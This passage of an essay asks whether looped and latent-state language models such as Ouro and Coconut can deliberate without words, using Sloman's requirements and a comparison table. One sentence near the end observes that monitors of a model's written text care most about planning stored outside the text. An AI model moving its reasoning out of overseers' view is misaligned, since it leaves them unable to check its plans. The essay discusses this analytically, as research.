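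The claim that reflection needs words would be false for looped models if one detected and repaired a fault in its own unwritten reasoning, and if an intervention showed that the repair depended on a representation of that reasoning. The puzzle solver in *Generative Recursive Reasoning* has a modest ability to detect faults, since an extra output estimates whether its current answer is right. But the estimate is a single number that doesn't show which step went wrong, so the network couldn't use it to decide what to change.

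### Several boundaries

Sloman doesn't think a single line separates reactive systems from fully deliberative ones. In his 2010 paper he described many intermediate cases, and in 2004 he wrote that there are no "correct" places to draw the boundaries, only a need to agree on them. This suggests asking which of his requirements a design meets instead of whether it deliberates. The table does this for three kinds of model from earlier sections. It shows what each design makes possible, which may be more than any trained model does. The assignments are an interpretation of Sloman's requirements and don't come from his papers.

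| Requirement | Two fixed loops | Learned stopping | Latent state carried across tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representing and comparing possibilities | Depends on training | Depends on training | Depends on training |
| Building longer structures when a problem needs them | No, the depth is fixed | Only up to the maximum number of loops | Yes, by adding steps |
| Keeping a partial result available to every layer | Only until the token is finished | Only until the token is finished | Yes |
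| Controlling the process | No | When to stop | Not by itself |

A model with two fixed loops, such as Nanbeige4.2-3B, runs every token through both, and once the token is finished, only the text the model has written returns to layer 1. Raschka and Alexander mostly have this case in mind, and here the comparison with a deeper ordinary model is hard to fault.

Learned stopping adds a little control. Besides Ouro's gate, Raschka describes Mixture-of-Recursions, in which a learned router sets how many passes each token receives. Neither mechanism gives the model a place to store a result for later. A person working this way could choose how long to look at each word of a problem, but would have to write down anything they wanted to remember at the next word.

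A carried latent state, as in Coconut, supplies the missing storage but not control. With a preset number of latent thoughts, the model goes through all of them even if it finds the answer early. Ouro has some control but no lasting store for hidden results, so neither design is simply a more advanced version of the other.

Metamanagement would need both a record of earlier steps and the ability to change course, so that a model could notice that its last 20 steps had led nowhere and act on it. The second stage of Ouro's gate training measures only how much a single loop reduced the loss. A carried state combined with a learned rule for stopping or starting over could in principle do more. Even then, the first row of the table would depend on what the model had learned to do with them.

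Written reasoning can provide everything in the table. A model can write "suppose", set out two plans, list the problems with each, return to the first, and write that it is abandoning an approach. Looped models such as Ouro also write, so the complete system may well deliberate even if its loops never do. In that case the loops would be fast and necessary but contribute little to the argument, roughly as recognising words does when someone reads a contract.

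One can object that dividing the question up like this is too easy, since nearly every system meets some requirement. Even a thermostat controls a process. A list of features also doesn't show which of them matter, because that depends on why one is asking. Someone who monitors a model's text for signs of a harmful plan cares mainly about storage and comparison outside the text, and little about whether the model decides for itself when to stop. An engineer trying to cut the cost of running the model may have the opposite priorities.

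The claim that there are several boundaries predicts that researchers will keep finding models with some of these abilities but not others. It would be wrong if models trained to carry a latent state began to compare options and abandon poor ones as soon as they kept partial results, with no separate training for either. A single boundary, the ability to store partial results, would then be enough. So far the abilities look separable. Ouro's gate can predict to some extent when another loop will help, but nothing shows that its loops compare candidates. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model can solve a very hard puzzle yet fail to retain the solution to an easy one.
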